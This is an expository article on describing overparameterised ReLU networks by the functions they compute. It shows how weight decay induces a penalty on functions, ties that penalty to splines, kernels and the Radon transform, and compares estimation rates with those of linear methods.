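# Overparameterised neural networks described as nonparametric functions

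## What does it mean to describe a network by its function instead of its weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a prediction f(x). Training adjusts the weights until the predictions agree with a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well. The architecture and the examples therefore don't determine what the network will predict for a new input.

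One approach is to describe the function a network computes instead of its weights. The function is treated as nonparametric, meaning that it isn't restricted to a form with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Training selects the function that best balances fit to the examples against some penalty on the function itself, and the main task is to identify that penalty.

### Networks, loss and weight decay

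The simplest architecture has one hidden layer. Between input and output stand k hidden units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, subtracts a threshold and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice, and the one on which much of the theory rests, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: (z)₊ = max(0, z). The output is a weighted sum of the units' results:

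f(x) = v₁(w₁·x − b₁)₊ + … + vₖ(wₖ·x − bₖ)₊ + c

Here each wᵢ is a list of d inner weights, each vᵢ is a single outer weight, and the thresholds bᵢ and the constant c are the biases. The width of the layer is k. The depth L is the number of layers of weights, so this network has L = 2. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one hidden layer into the next. If the input is a single number, each unit contributes a ramp, flat on one side of its threshold and sloped on the other. The sum of these ramps is a chain of straight segments with at most k bends.

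The training loss measures how badly the network fits N examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N). A standard loss is the sum of the squared errors (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, with a coefficient λ that sets the trade-off between small weights and small errors. In the results below, the penalty usually excludes the biases.

A network is overparameterised when it has enough adjustable weights to fit the training data exactly in many different ways. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) argues that the number of weights is no longer the useful measure of complexity for such networks. A network that can fit any labels is, for practical purposes, infinitely large and able to represent essentially every function. The size of the weights is what limits it, and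 training controls that size either explicitly, through weight decay, or as a side effect of the algorithm.

### Why fitting the data is not enough

The function that equals yᵢ at each data point xᵢ and zero everywhere else has zero training loss, but it is useless because it predicts zero for every new input. *A Function-Space Tour of Data Science* (Parhi and Ongie, 2026) uses this "spikes" function to show what goes wrong when the space of candidate functions is too large. A ReLU network can approximate it but cannot compute it exactly, since the network's output is continuous. With one-dimensional inputs, three units can form a narrow tent-shaped function, and placing one over each data point fits all the labels. Straight lines joining the data points also reach zero loss, and so do curves that swing wildly between them. Because all of these functions have the same squared error on the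 training data, choosing among them requires a criterion other than the loss.

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance, some sufficiently wide network approximates the function within that tolerance. It does not determine which weights training will find. Parhi and Ongie call the theorem's frequent use as an explanation of why networks work "meaningless", because every reasonable family of models has the same property, including polynomials, Fourier series and wavelets. A high-degree polynomial and a wide network can pass through the same ten points and differ greatly between them, even though either family could approximate the other's curve.

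Counting units is also the wrong measure if weight size is what matters. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, point out that approximating most smooth functions takes an ever-growing number of units as the allowed error shrinks. For broad classes of smooth functions, though, the total size of the weights can stay below a fixed bound even as the error goes to zero. They therefore ask how large the weights must be to produce a given function.

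### One function, many weights

The size of the weights is not yet a property of the function, as a single neuron already shows. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, take the neuron v(w·x)₊ and any positive number γ. Dividing v by γ and multiplying w by γ changes nothing in the output, because a positive factor passes straight through the ReLU:

(v/γ)(γw·x)₊ = v(w·x)₊

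So infinitely many pairs of weights compute the same function, and some of those pairs are as large as one likes.

Weight decay does distinguish between them. Write |w| for the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and suppose v = 8 and |w| = 2. The penalty (v² + |w|²)/2 is then (64 + 4)/2 = 34. Rescaling with γ = 2 gives v = 4 and |w| = 4, the same function, and a penalty of 16. No rescaling does better. For any two numbers a and b, the inequality (a − b)² ≥ 0 rearranges to (a² + b²)/2 ≥ ab. Putting a = |v|/γ and b = γ|w| gives

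(v²/γ² + γ²|w|²)/2 ≥ |v||w|

with equality when the two sizes match, that is, when γ² = |v|/|w|. Parhi and Ongie call the matching condition neural balance: at a global minimum of a weight-decay objective, each ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights of equal length. The least penalty, |v||w|, no longer depends on which of the equivalent pairs one started from.

Unlike the sum of squares, the total of the products stays the same, at |v||w|, when the neuron is split into two identical copies, each with outer weight v/2. Extra width therefore adds nothing to this total, which is part of the reason the width can grow without limit in a theory built on weight size.

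A linear model f(x) = w·x doesn't need this distinction between weights and function. Rosasco's MIT lecture slides, *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*, contrast it with a neural network. Adding the weights of two linear models adds their functions, and the length of w is a norm on functions, a measure of size that scales with the function and obeys the triangle inequality. Neither property holds for the weights of a neural network.

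### Parameter cost, representation cost and native space

The remedy is to minimise the ambiguity away. Let θ stand for all the weights together and f_θ for the function they compute. The parameter cost C(θ) is the penalty as computed from the weights, for instance half the sum of their squares. For a function that some network computes exactly, take the smallest parameter cost among all the networks that compute it:

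R₀(f) = inf { C(θ) : f_θ = f }

The symbol inf, for infimum, means the greatest lower bound, which networks may approach without reaching. R₀(f) depends only on the function f.

This definition is still too narrow. A finite ReLU network computes only functions made of finitely many linear pieces, so R₀ gives no finite value to x², even though networks can approximate it with bounded R₀. Between 0 and 1, we can approximate the parabola by joining n + 1 equally spaced points on it with straight lines. The first segment has slope 1/n, and the slope rises by 2/n at each of the n − 1 bends. One ReLU unit supplies each change of slope, so after balancing the weights, R₀ is at most 1/n + 2(n − 1)/n = 2 − 1/n. As n increases, the approximation improves and the number of units grows without bound, but R₀ stays below 2.

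The representation cost R(f) therefore includes limits. It is the smallest parameter cost at which any network, however wide, can represent or approach f. When the inputs fill a closed, bounded region, Ongie and Parhi show that under mild conditions it equals

R(f) = lim (ε → 0) inf { C(θ) : |f_θ(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x }

A function's representation cost is the lowest cost of any network that approximates it within an error ε, in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. When inputs range over all of space, Ongie and colleagues require the approximation to hold on larger and larger balls. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) interprets the representation cost as the penalty that weight decay on the parameters induces on functions. The native space is the set of all functions with finite representation cost. Functions in this space that no finite network computes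 count as "infinite-width" networks.

Bounding the cost excludes the spikes. A tent of height 1 that rises and falls over a distance ε on each side of its peak needs slope changes of 1/ε, −2/ε and 1/ε, so its cost is 4/ε, which grows without bound as the tent narrows. More generally, a one-hidden-layer network can never be steeper than the sum of its products |vᵢ||wᵢ|, which is at most its parameter cost. A function with finite cost therefore has a bounded slope, and no sequence of networks with bounded cost can converge to a spike.

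By the same argument, some continuous functions lie outside the native space. The square root of x on the interval from 0 to 1 is excluded because it becomes infinitely steep at zero, although networks can approximate it to any accuracy. Parhi and Ongie note that the native space is usually strictly smaller than the space of continuous functions. Universal approximation is a different property from finite representation cost, and only the second affects which function a penalised fit produces.

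### When the two problems agree

There are now two optimisation problems. The original one searches over weights and minimises

loss(f_θ(x₁), …, f_θ(x_N)) + λC(θ)

The function-space problem searches over the whole native space and minimises

loss(f(x₁), …, f(x_N)) + λR(f)

The second problem has more candidates, so it could in principle reach a lower value. Ongie and Parhi prove that it does not if the loss is a continuous function of the predictions, as the squared error is. This is because, for any f in the native space, there are finite networks arbitrarily close to f with costs arbitrarily close to R(f). Their predictions at the N data points are also close to those of f, so with a continuous loss the networks come arbitrarily close to the value f achieves.

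If predictions must equal the labels exactly, a network that only nearly fits them does not qualify. Ongie and Parhi recover the equality in this case under two further conditions. First, the networks must be able to produce any set of values at the data points. Second, some root of the cost must scale as a power of the function's size, and its value for f + g must be at most the sum of its values for f and g. One can then make a near fit exact by adding small correcting networks, and the added cost shrinks with the error.

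The two problems have the same minimum value, and if some weights solve the original problem, the function they compute solves the function-space problem. The reverse holds only if a finite network can compute the best function exactly, at a parameter cost equal to R(f). For networks with one hidden layer, Savarese and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, observe that some solution needs at most N + 1 units for N data points. The function-space problem therefore describes finite networks of this kind once they have about as many units as there are data points. R(f) does not account for the limited width of narrower networks.

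All of this concerns global minima. Ongie and Parhi set aside the question of which algorithm is used to find them, and gradient descent on the weights may not reach one.

### The older case: splines and kernels

Statisticians were penalising functions directly long before networks became large. The cubic smoothing spline, for a single numerical input, is the function that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

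over all functions whose second derivative has a finite squared integral. The second derivative measures bending. With λ near zero the curve passes almost through every point, and as λ grows it stiffens towards the best-fitting straight line.

The search covers an infinite-dimensional space of functions, but its solution is a natural cubic spline. This is a chain of cubic polynomials joined smoothly at the data points, with second and third derivatives equal to zero at the two ends. *One-step smoothing splines instrumental regression* (2023) explains why. If a candidate curve is not such a spline, the natural cubic spline through the candidate's values at the data points fits equally well and bends less, so the candidate was not the best. The spline form thus follows from the penalty. Heckman (2011), in *The theory and application of penalized methods*, reviews how far this reduction to finitely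 many dimensions extends to other penalties and other kinds of data.

The general structure behind it is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is needed to rule out the spikes. If the penalty were ∫ f(x)² dx, the spikes function would have zero loss and zero penalty, because a spike at a single point adds nothing to an integral. Penalising derivatives prevents this if their order is high enough. Parhi and Ongie show that squeezing a bump of fixed height to width ε in d dimensions changes the size of its derivatives of order s (the square root of their squared integral) by the factor ε^(d/2 − s). As ε shrinks, this factor goes to zero if s is less than d/2, so the penalty doesn't prevent spikes. If s is greater than d/2, the factor grows without bound. The smoothing spline has d = 1 and s = 2, so its penalty does prevent them.

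A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a space of functions with an inner product and a norm ‖f‖ that limits the function's value at every input. For each x there is a constant Cₓ such that |f(x)| ≤ Cₓ‖f‖, so a function with a tall spike must have a large norm. Each such space corresponds to exactly one kernel k(x, z), a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 when x and z coincide and decays as they move apart. The space consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel placed at chosen centres, f(x) = a₁k(x, z₁) + … + aₘk(x, zₘ), together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of each sum is Σ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ), taken over all pairs of centres. The norm is therefore small for functions that can be built from a few copies of the kernel with small weights.

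For a penalty of λ‖f‖², the representer theorem reduces the search to N numbers. There is a solution of the form

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + a_N k(x, x_N)

with one copy of the kernel at each data point. To see why, split any candidate into a combination of these N copies and a remainder at right angles to all of them. In an RKHS the inner product of f with the copy centred at x equals f(x), so the remainder is zero at every data point. It does nothing for the fit and adds to the norm, and the best choice is to drop it.

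The smoothing spline differs in that its penalty is zero for every straight line. The penalty is therefore only a seminorm, a measure of size that can be zero for nonzero functions. Wahba (2013), in *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment*, recalls how she and George Kimeldorf noticed around 1970 that the spline's function space was an RKHS with this seminorm. The solution then consists of functions tied to the data points plus an unpenalised part, here a straight line. *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (2026) shows the same division in the kernel, which is the sum of one kernel for the unpenalised polynomials and another for everything else. The paper also states that the fitted values depend linearly on the labels, so doubling every label doubles the whole curve.

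Kernel methods fit the general scheme exactly. Ongie and Parhi start from weighted sums of kernel copies, for a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, and take Σ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) as the parameter cost. They show that the representation cost is then the squared RKHS norm and the native space is the RKHS. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weight decay, Ongie and colleagues prove that no kernel has an RKHS norm equal to the representation cost. The method therefore resembles the one used for splines, but the penalty has to be derived separately.

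### Three ways to obtain a penalty

The approach described so far derives the penalty on functions, R(f), from weight decay. It minimises the penalty on parameters over all weights that give the same function f, including limits. This yields a theorem about the global minima of a stated objective. The hard part is writing R(f) as a readable formula, which researchers have done for networks with one hidden layer but only partly for deeper ones.

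Another approach starts from the training process. Networks often reach zero loss with no penalty in the objective, and gradient descent from a random start still arrives at one of the many functions that fit the data. Parhi and Ongie recount the clearest case, a 2018 result of Jacot and colleagues. For a network with weights θ, the "tangent kernel" at two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to θ at those inputs. As the hidden layers of a randomly initialised network become infinitely wide, this kernel approaches an explicit kernel that stays constant during training. In this limit the hidden features stay as initialised, training reduces to kernel regression, and an RKHS norm takes the place of the missing penalty. Other limits, in which the features change during training, give different results.

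The remaining option is to choose a penalty because it seems to behave like the one used on the weights. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, study pairs of networks that predict both a value and the noise around it. They replace the networks with free, twice-differentiable functions. Because these functions have no weights to decay, Wong-Toi and colleagues instead penalise the Dirichlet energy, the average squared length of the function's gradient, which they call a "somewhat comparable substitute". They argue that the resulting description doesn't depend on any details of the architecture, provided the network is sufficiently overparameterised.

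Wong-Toi and colleagues give three reasons for substituting the Dirichlet energy for weight decay. For a linear model f(x) = w·x the gradient is w, so the Dirichlet energy is exactly |w|². A very strong penalty of either kind forces a constant function, and a vanishing one permits overfitting. Earlier experiments also found that networks trained with weight decay have lower values of a closely related quantity. These reasons make the analogy reasonable but don't show that the two penalties select the same function, and the squeezing rule for bumps gives a reason to doubt that they do. The Dirichlet energy uses first derivatives, s = 1, so in three or more dimensions a spike over an isolated data point adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas weight decay in a ReLU network penalises it heavily in every dimension. Wong-Toi and colleagues write the fit as an average over a continuous distribution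 of inputs, so a spike at a single point doesn't improve it, but a real training set consists of isolated points.

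## What penalty on functions does weight decay impose in a network with one hidden layer?

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single numerical input, Savarese and colleagues found an exact formula for the representation cost. When weight decay leaves out the biases, the cost is

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The first term adds up the sizes of all the changes in the slope of f as x runs from left to right, whether the slope increases or decreases. If f consists of straight segments, these changes occur only where the segments meet. The second term depends only on the slopes far to the left and far to the right, and it is the larger term when f is steep but hardly bends. A straight line of slope 1 has no bends, so its penalty of 2 comes entirely from the second term.

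### From squared weights to bends

The derivation applies the rescaling argument for a single neuron to every hidden unit separately. A unit's bias rescales along with its inner weight, which is free because the penalty ignores biases, so at the best balance unit i contributes |vᵢ||wᵢ| to the cost. A further rescaling gives every inner weight length 1 without changing these products, and the cost of the whole network becomes

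|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₖ|

The penalty on squares has become a penalty on absolute values. Parhi and Ongie call this the "secret sparsity" of weight decay. Statisticians penalise sums of absolute values, most famously in the lasso regression method, to make many coefficients exactly zero. Shrinking a coefficient from 0.1 to zero reduces an absolute-value penalty by 0.1 but a squared penalty by only 0.01, so small coefficients are much less likely to remain nonzero under the absolute-value penalty.

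With one input, an inner weight of length 1 is either +1 or −1, which leaves only two kinds of unit. The right-facing unit v(x − t)₊ is flat to the left of its threshold t and has slope v to the right. The left-facing unit v(t − x)₊ has slope −v to the left of t and is flat to the right. In both cases the slope rises by v at t, so both units make the same bend. If several units share a threshold, the bend there is the sum of their outer weights, and its size is at most the sum of their absolute values. Adding over all thresholds gives

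|v₁| + … + |vₖ| ≥ ∫ |f″(x)| dx

The direction a unit faces affects only the straight-line part of the function, because (x − t)₊ − (t − x)₊ = x − t. Far to the right only the right-facing units are active, so f′(∞) is the sum of their outer weights. Far to the left, f′(−∞) is minus the sum of the outer weights of the left-facing units. Adding these two slopes therefore gives the difference between the two sums, and this too cannot exceed the total of the absolute values:

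|v₁| + … + |vₖ| ≥ |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|

The penalty is thus at least the larger of the two terms, and some network attains this bound. If f bends upward by j at t, a network can split the bend between a right-facing unit with outer weight a and a left-facing unit with outer weight j − a. For any a between 0 and j, the pair adds exactly j to the penalty and contributes 2a − j to f′(−∞) + f′(∞), which can be any value from −j to j. Downward bends work the same way with the signs reversed. Suitable splits can therefore produce any value of f′(−∞) + f′(∞) up to ∫ |f″| in size without increasing the penalty. If f needs a value that exceeds this by D, an opposed pair of units with outer weights D/2 and −D/2 supplies the missing straight line. The pair adds D to the penalty, bringing the total to |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|.

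When the learned function f is curved, the sum over units becomes an integral over a continuous range of thresholds, and the second derivative f″(t) is the density of outer weight at threshold t.

The first term differs from the penalty of the cubic smoothing spline only in having |f″| where the spline has f″(x)². If the slope of f changes by 1 at a constant rate over an interval of width h, the integral of |f″| is 1 whatever h is, but the integral of f″(x)² is 1/h, which grows without bound as h approaches zero. A smoothing spline therefore never has a corner, while weight decay penalises a sharp corner and a gradual curve equally if their total change in slope is the same.

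### Why about N units are enough

The formula also shows why a finite network can solve the function-space problem. Suppose a smooth function passes through N data points, numbered in order of input, and lₙ is the slope of the straight line joining point n to point n + 1. By the mean value theorem, the function has slope lₙ somewhere between those two points. Its slope must therefore take the values l₁, l₂, …, l_{N−1} in order, so the total change in slope is at least |l₂ − l₁| + |l₃ − l₂| + … + |l_{N−1} − l_{N−2}|. Joining the points with straight lines achieves this minimum, with bends only at the data points.

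Savarese and colleagues prove that this straight-line interpolant, with suitably chosen slopes beyond the first and last points, always minimises R(f) among functions that fit the data. The result also holds for a fit with errors and λ > 0, because joining the best function's values at the data points with straight lines leaves the loss unchanged and does not increase R(f). The solution has at most N bends. Each bend needs one unit, and splitting one bend between two units is enough to set the outer slopes correctly, so N + 1 units suffice.

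The same count holds with more inputs, for a more general reason. A unit affects the loss only through the list of its values at the N data points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of such lists, even of infinitely many, is also a weighted average of at most N + 1 of them.

### Different functions at the same cost

The straight-line interpolant minimises the penalty, but usually other functions do too. Consider the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), where the lines joining neighbouring points have slopes 0, 1 and 2. Any smooth fit must have slope 0 somewhere between the first two points and slope 2 somewhere between the last two, so the penalty is at least 2 for any such fit.

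At least three different functions reach this minimum. The first is the straight-line interpolant, whose slope increases by 1 at x = 1 and by 1 at x = 2. The second is zero up to x = 1, follows the parabola (x − 1)² from 1 to 2, and continues as a straight line of slope 2, so its second derivative is 2 over an interval of length 1. The third is the single neuron 2(x − 1.5)₊, whose slope increases by 2 at x = 1.5. All three have outer slopes of 0 and 2, so both terms of the formula equal 2.

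At x = 1.5 the three functions equal 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Weighted averages of them also fit the data with a penalty of 2, so the prediction at that input can be anything between 0 and 0.5. The smoothing-spline penalty selects a single function, the natural cubic spline through the four points, which equals 0.35 at x = 1.5. The spline's slope falls below 0 at the left end and rises above 2 at the right, so its ∫ |f″| is 2.4 and weight decay doesn't select it.

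Savarese and colleagues observed this freedom in trained networks. They fitted 10 points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using the squared error and a small weight-decay coefficient of λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible penalty for a perfect fit, 4.35, but they computed different functions. In one stretch where the slope of the straight-line interpolant changed abruptly, a network's slope changed gradually by the same total amount. The penalty therefore does not always determine the function. Something else, such as the starting weights or the path of training, must have determined which of the equally penalised functions each network learned.

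### Penalising the biases as well

The freedom depends on the convention that biases cost nothing. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, included the biases in the sum of squares. They also gave the network an unpenalised straight-line term, known as a skip connection because it passes from input to output without going through the hidden layer. The balanced cost of a unit is then |v|√(w² + b²). With w = 1 the bias is the threshold t, so a bend of size j at t costs |j|√(1 + t²), and the representation cost becomes

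∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

Bends far from x = 0 now cost more than bends near it, and moving the origin of the input scale changes the penalty. For the four points, the three functions no longer tie:

| Function | Value at x = 1.5 | Cost with biases free | Cost with biases penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between the points | 0.5 | 2 | 3.650 |
| Parabola between 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 3.620 |
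| Single neuron 2(x − 1.5)₊ | 0 | 2 | 3.606 |

The ordering follows from the shape of √(1 + t²). All three functions start along the line y = 0 and end along the line y = 2x − 3. These lines meet at x = 1.5, so the average position of the bending is 1.5 in every case. Because √(1 + t²) curves upward, spreading the bending to either side of 1.5 gives a larger penalty than putting it all there.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that when the biases are penalised, every data set with one input has a unique minimum-penalty fit. This fit has at most N − 1 bends, whereas some minimum-penalty fits with free biases have infinitely many. They also give a condition under which the unique fit has the fewest bends of any function that fits the data. The condition fails only if six or more consecutive points lie along a strictly convex or strictly concave stretch of the straight-line interpolant. The four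 points meet the condition, so the minimiser is 2(x − 1.5)₊, the only fit with a single bend. Data from a smooth curve such as a parabola can easily break the condition, and Boursier and Flammarion construct a case where it fails and the minimum-penalty fit has more bends than necessary.

The experiment used networks of 200 hidden units with λ = 10⁻³ and no skip connection. When the penalty included the biases, the trained function had two bends, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty excluded the biases, the thresholds were scattered, one corner was almost smooth, and there was an additional bend at x = 0.

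But when the initial weights were small, both versions gave functions with few bends. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to the training algorithm, which updates biases and weights in the same way and so limits the size of both, even when the explicit penalty covers only the weights. This would explain why practitioners rarely notice a difference between the two conventions. Boursier and Flammarion think functions with fewer bends are likely to predict better, but the existing guarantees on prediction error depend on the size of the weights, not the number of units.

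### Several inputs: creases instead of bends

With two inputs, a hidden unit v(w·x − b)₊ is flat on one side of the line w·x = b and slopes on the other, like a sheet of paper folded along a crease. With d inputs, the crease is a hyperplane, a flat set of dimension d − 1. The vector w is perpendicular to the crease, and if w has length 1, b is the crease's signed distance from the origin. The penalty is still the sum of |v| over all creases, but finding that sum from f alone is harder than with one input.

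Savarese and colleagues showed that the penalty cannot be calculated by measuring how sharply f curves at each point and integrating over the whole space. A crease runs to infinity, so to get a finite answer one must divide the integral by the size of the crease inside a very large ball. Certain bumps that fade away from the origin then have zero penalty, although weight decay gives the networks that produce them a positive penalty. Under such a measure, a network could fit any data with zero penalty by using one bump per point.

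Ongie and colleagues found the correct penalty in 2019 by recovering the weight on each crease. They started with the Laplacian of f, the sum of its second derivatives along the coordinate axes. The Laplacian of a single unit is zero except on the crease, where it is concentrated with strength v. For a whole network, the Laplacian at a point x therefore adds up the outer weights of all the creases through x.

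The next step is to undo this addition using the Radon transform, which gives a function's integrals over every hyperplane. Computed tomography reconstructs an image of the body from measurements of this kind. Summing over all hyperplanes through a point is the dual of this transform. Its known inverse first applies a power of the Laplacian, (−Δ)^((d−1)/2), to sharpen the blur that the summing causes, and then integrates the result over each hyperplane. This gives the weight on every crease, and the penalty is the integral of the absolute weights.

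For an odd number of inputs and a sufficiently smooth function that is integrable over the whole space, the result is

R₁(f) = γ ∫∫ |∂ᵇ Rf(w, b)| db dw, with γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1))

Here Rf is the Radon transform of f, ∂ᵇ stands for d + 1 derivatives with respect to the offset b, and the subscript 1 means that the network has a free linear term. Integrating f over each hyperplane perpendicular to a direction w gives a function of b alone. The penalty is the integral of the absolute value of that function's (d + 1)th derivative, added up over all directions. With one input, each hyperplane is a single point and the formula reduces to ∫ |f″|. An even number of inputs requires an additional filter. Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to functions with creases, for which the derivatives do not exist in the ordinary sense, and confirm that a unit with |w| = 1 has penalty |v|.

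Without the free linear term, the penalty is at least the larger of R₁(f) and 2|g| and at most their sum, where g is the average gradient of f far from the origin. With one input, 2|g| is |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|, and the penalty always equals the lower bound. With two inputs it can be higher, and for the function |x₁| + x₂ it equals the upper bound, R₁(f) + 2|g|.

### Which functions have finite cost

Because the penalty involves d + 1 derivatives, a function that varies in all directions generally has to be smooth for the penalty to be finite. Ongie and colleagues show that, for odd d, the penalty is finite if the function and all its derivatives up to order d + 1 are integrable. They also show that, for odd d of at least three, a round bump equal to (1 − |x|²)^k inside the unit ball and zero outside has a finite penalty exactly when k is at least (d + 1)/2. The bump with k = 2 has a penalty of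 about 46 with three inputs and an infinite penalty with five. Squeezing any function to a fraction ε of its width multiplies R₁ by 1/ε, whatever the number of inputs.

The penalty is infinite for some simple functions, such as the pyramid (1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)₊, which has only a few flat faces. A network with one hidden layer can only approximate this pyramid, and the weights grow without bound as the approximation improves. Intuitively, each hidden unit creases the function along an entire line, so other units must cancel the crease beyond the ends of the pyramid's edges. A network with two hidden layers can represent it exactly, because the pyramid is a ReLU applied to a sum of ReLUs.

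Data usually occupy a bounded region, and the behaviour of f outside it is then irrelevant. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) describes the native space in that setting. A function on the region belongs to this space if and only if it has an extension to the whole space whose Radon transform is smooth in the required sense.

### A representer theorem for neurons

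Ongie and colleagues identified the penalty but did not study the problem of fitting data with it. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, took up that problem. They minimise a loss plus λR₁(f) over the whole native space and prove that some solution has the form

f(x) = v₁(w₁·x − b₁)₊ + … + v_K(w_K·x − b_K)₊ + a·x + c

with K at most N − (d + 1). The penalty is zero for the linear part a·x + c, which can fit d + 1 points on its own, and this is why the bound falls short of N by that amount. The theorem requires a strictly convex loss and data points that determine a linear part uniquely. For the four points above it allows two units, which is what the straight-line interpolant uses, while the single neuron needs only one. A network with a skip connection and at least N − (d + 1) hidden units, trained with weight decay to a global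 minimum, solves the function-space problem.

The theorem resembles the one for kernels, but a kernel solution is unique and its pieces are fixed at the data points. Here the creases can lie anywhere and face any direction, and the fit determines their positions as well as their weights. This freedom made the proof harder because the offsets b are unbounded, so the creases might move off to infinity in a sequence of ever better networks. Parhi and Nowak therefore first had to show that a minimiser exists.

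The penalty also does not come from an inner product, whereas every kernel norm does. Any norm that comes from an inner product satisfies ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². If f and g are two units with different creases and a penalty of 1 each, then f + g and f − g each have a penalty of 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. Parhi and Nowak therefore work in a Banach space, which has a norm but need not have an inner product.

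*Function-Space Optimality of Neural Architectures with Multivariate Nonlinearities* (Parhi and Unser, 2025) extends the theorem to units that apply a nonlinear function to several weighted sums at once. The network again needs at most as many units as there are data points, however many inputs it has, and the penalty is again the sum of the absolute values of the outer weights.

### Functions that vary in few directions

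Because a network can orient its creases in any direction, it can represent one large class of functions with a small penalty. A ridge function depends on its d inputs only through a single weighted sum, f(x) = g(u·x), where u has length 1. A network can build it from units that all have w = u or w = −u, exactly as it would build g from a single input. Apart from any linear part, the penalty is ∫ |g″|, which does not depend on the number of inputs. For example, the function |x₁| has a penalty of 2 whether there are two inputs or a thousand. The penalty on a sum of several ridge functions is at most the sum of their separate penalties.

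The penalty on a round bump can grow roughly with the square of the number of inputs, d. Ongie and colleagues consider bumps of height 1 and radius 1 with smoothness parameter k = (d + 1)/2 + 2, which makes them slightly smoother than a finite penalty requires. They prove that the penalty lies between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5), so with 101 inputs it is at least 10,706.

Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, therefore describe the native space as one of mixed variation. It contains functions that are smooth in every direction and functions that are quite irregular, but only in a few directions. By contrast, functions in a kernel space whose norm measures smoothness equally in all directions must have more than d/2 derivatives, even if they depend on only one input.

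### How much this helps: approximation and estimation

The difference affects how many units and data points a good fit requires. For functions with a bounded penalty on a bounded region, Parhi and Nowak show that the best achievable error with K units, measured at the worst point of the region, is proportional to K^(−(d+3)/(2d)). As d grows, this approaches K^(−1/2). Parhi and Ongie give the classical rate for functions with s derivatives as K^(−s/d), which becomes extremely slow when d is large, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

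An argument that goes back to Andrew Barron's 1993 work explains why a rate of K^(−1/2) is possible in any dimension. A function with a finite penalty is a weighted average of hidden units, possibly infinitely many. Drawing K units at random according to their weights and averaging them gives an approximation whose typical error shrinks as K^(−1/2), just as the error of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the population's size.

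Estimation means recovering an unknown function from N noisy measurements. Parhi and Nowak prove that a network trained to a global minimum with weight decay and a suitable λ achieves an average squared error of order N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate over the whole class of functions with bounded penalty.

Linear methods, whose fitted values depend linearly on the labels, do worse. They include kernel regression, smoothing splines and networks whose hidden weights stay frozen. With one input, such a network gives curves like cubic splines instead of sharp bends. Parhi and Nowak show that no linear method can have a worst-case error below the order of N^(−3/(d+3)). For each rate, the table gives the factor by which the number of data points must grow to halve the error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

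| Number of inputs | Network with weight decay | Linear methods, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 20 billion |

A network's advantage over linear methods grows from slight with one input to enormous with many. A linear method fixes its building blocks before using the labels, so it needs blocks with creases in every direction, and the number of distinct directions grows very quickly with the number of inputs, d. A network can use the labels to determine where to place its creases.

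However, the comparison favours the network because it considers the hardest functions in the network's native space. A kernel method may do just as well on a function that is smooth in all directions. The rates also describe only how the error falls as N grows for a fixed number of inputs, d. Their constants can depend on d, so the table cannot be used to work out how many data points a given accuracy requires.

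### Does training reach the minimum?

The main objection to this theory is that it describes global minimisers. The estimation rate, for instance, holds for a network at a global minimum of its loss plus weight decay. Savarese and colleagues point out that R(f) is convex in f but that the corresponding problem in the weights isn't, so gradient descent may stop at a worse point.

One way to find the functions in the theory is to reformulate network training as a convex problem. Parhi and Ongie cite two 2021 examples of this, one by Ergen and Pilanci and one by Sahiner and colleagues. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, so a solver can't get stuck at a worse one. The functions can therefore be found in principle, but this is little evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't use the reformulation.

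The experiments support the theory more directly. Both networks that Savarese and colleagues trained reached the minimum penalty of 4.35, and Boursier and Flammarion's networks had few or many bends as the theory predicted. All of these networks had a single input and very little data, which is the easiest case. A similar check is much harder with hundreds of inputs, because the minimum penalty no longer has a formula as simple as the sum of bends.

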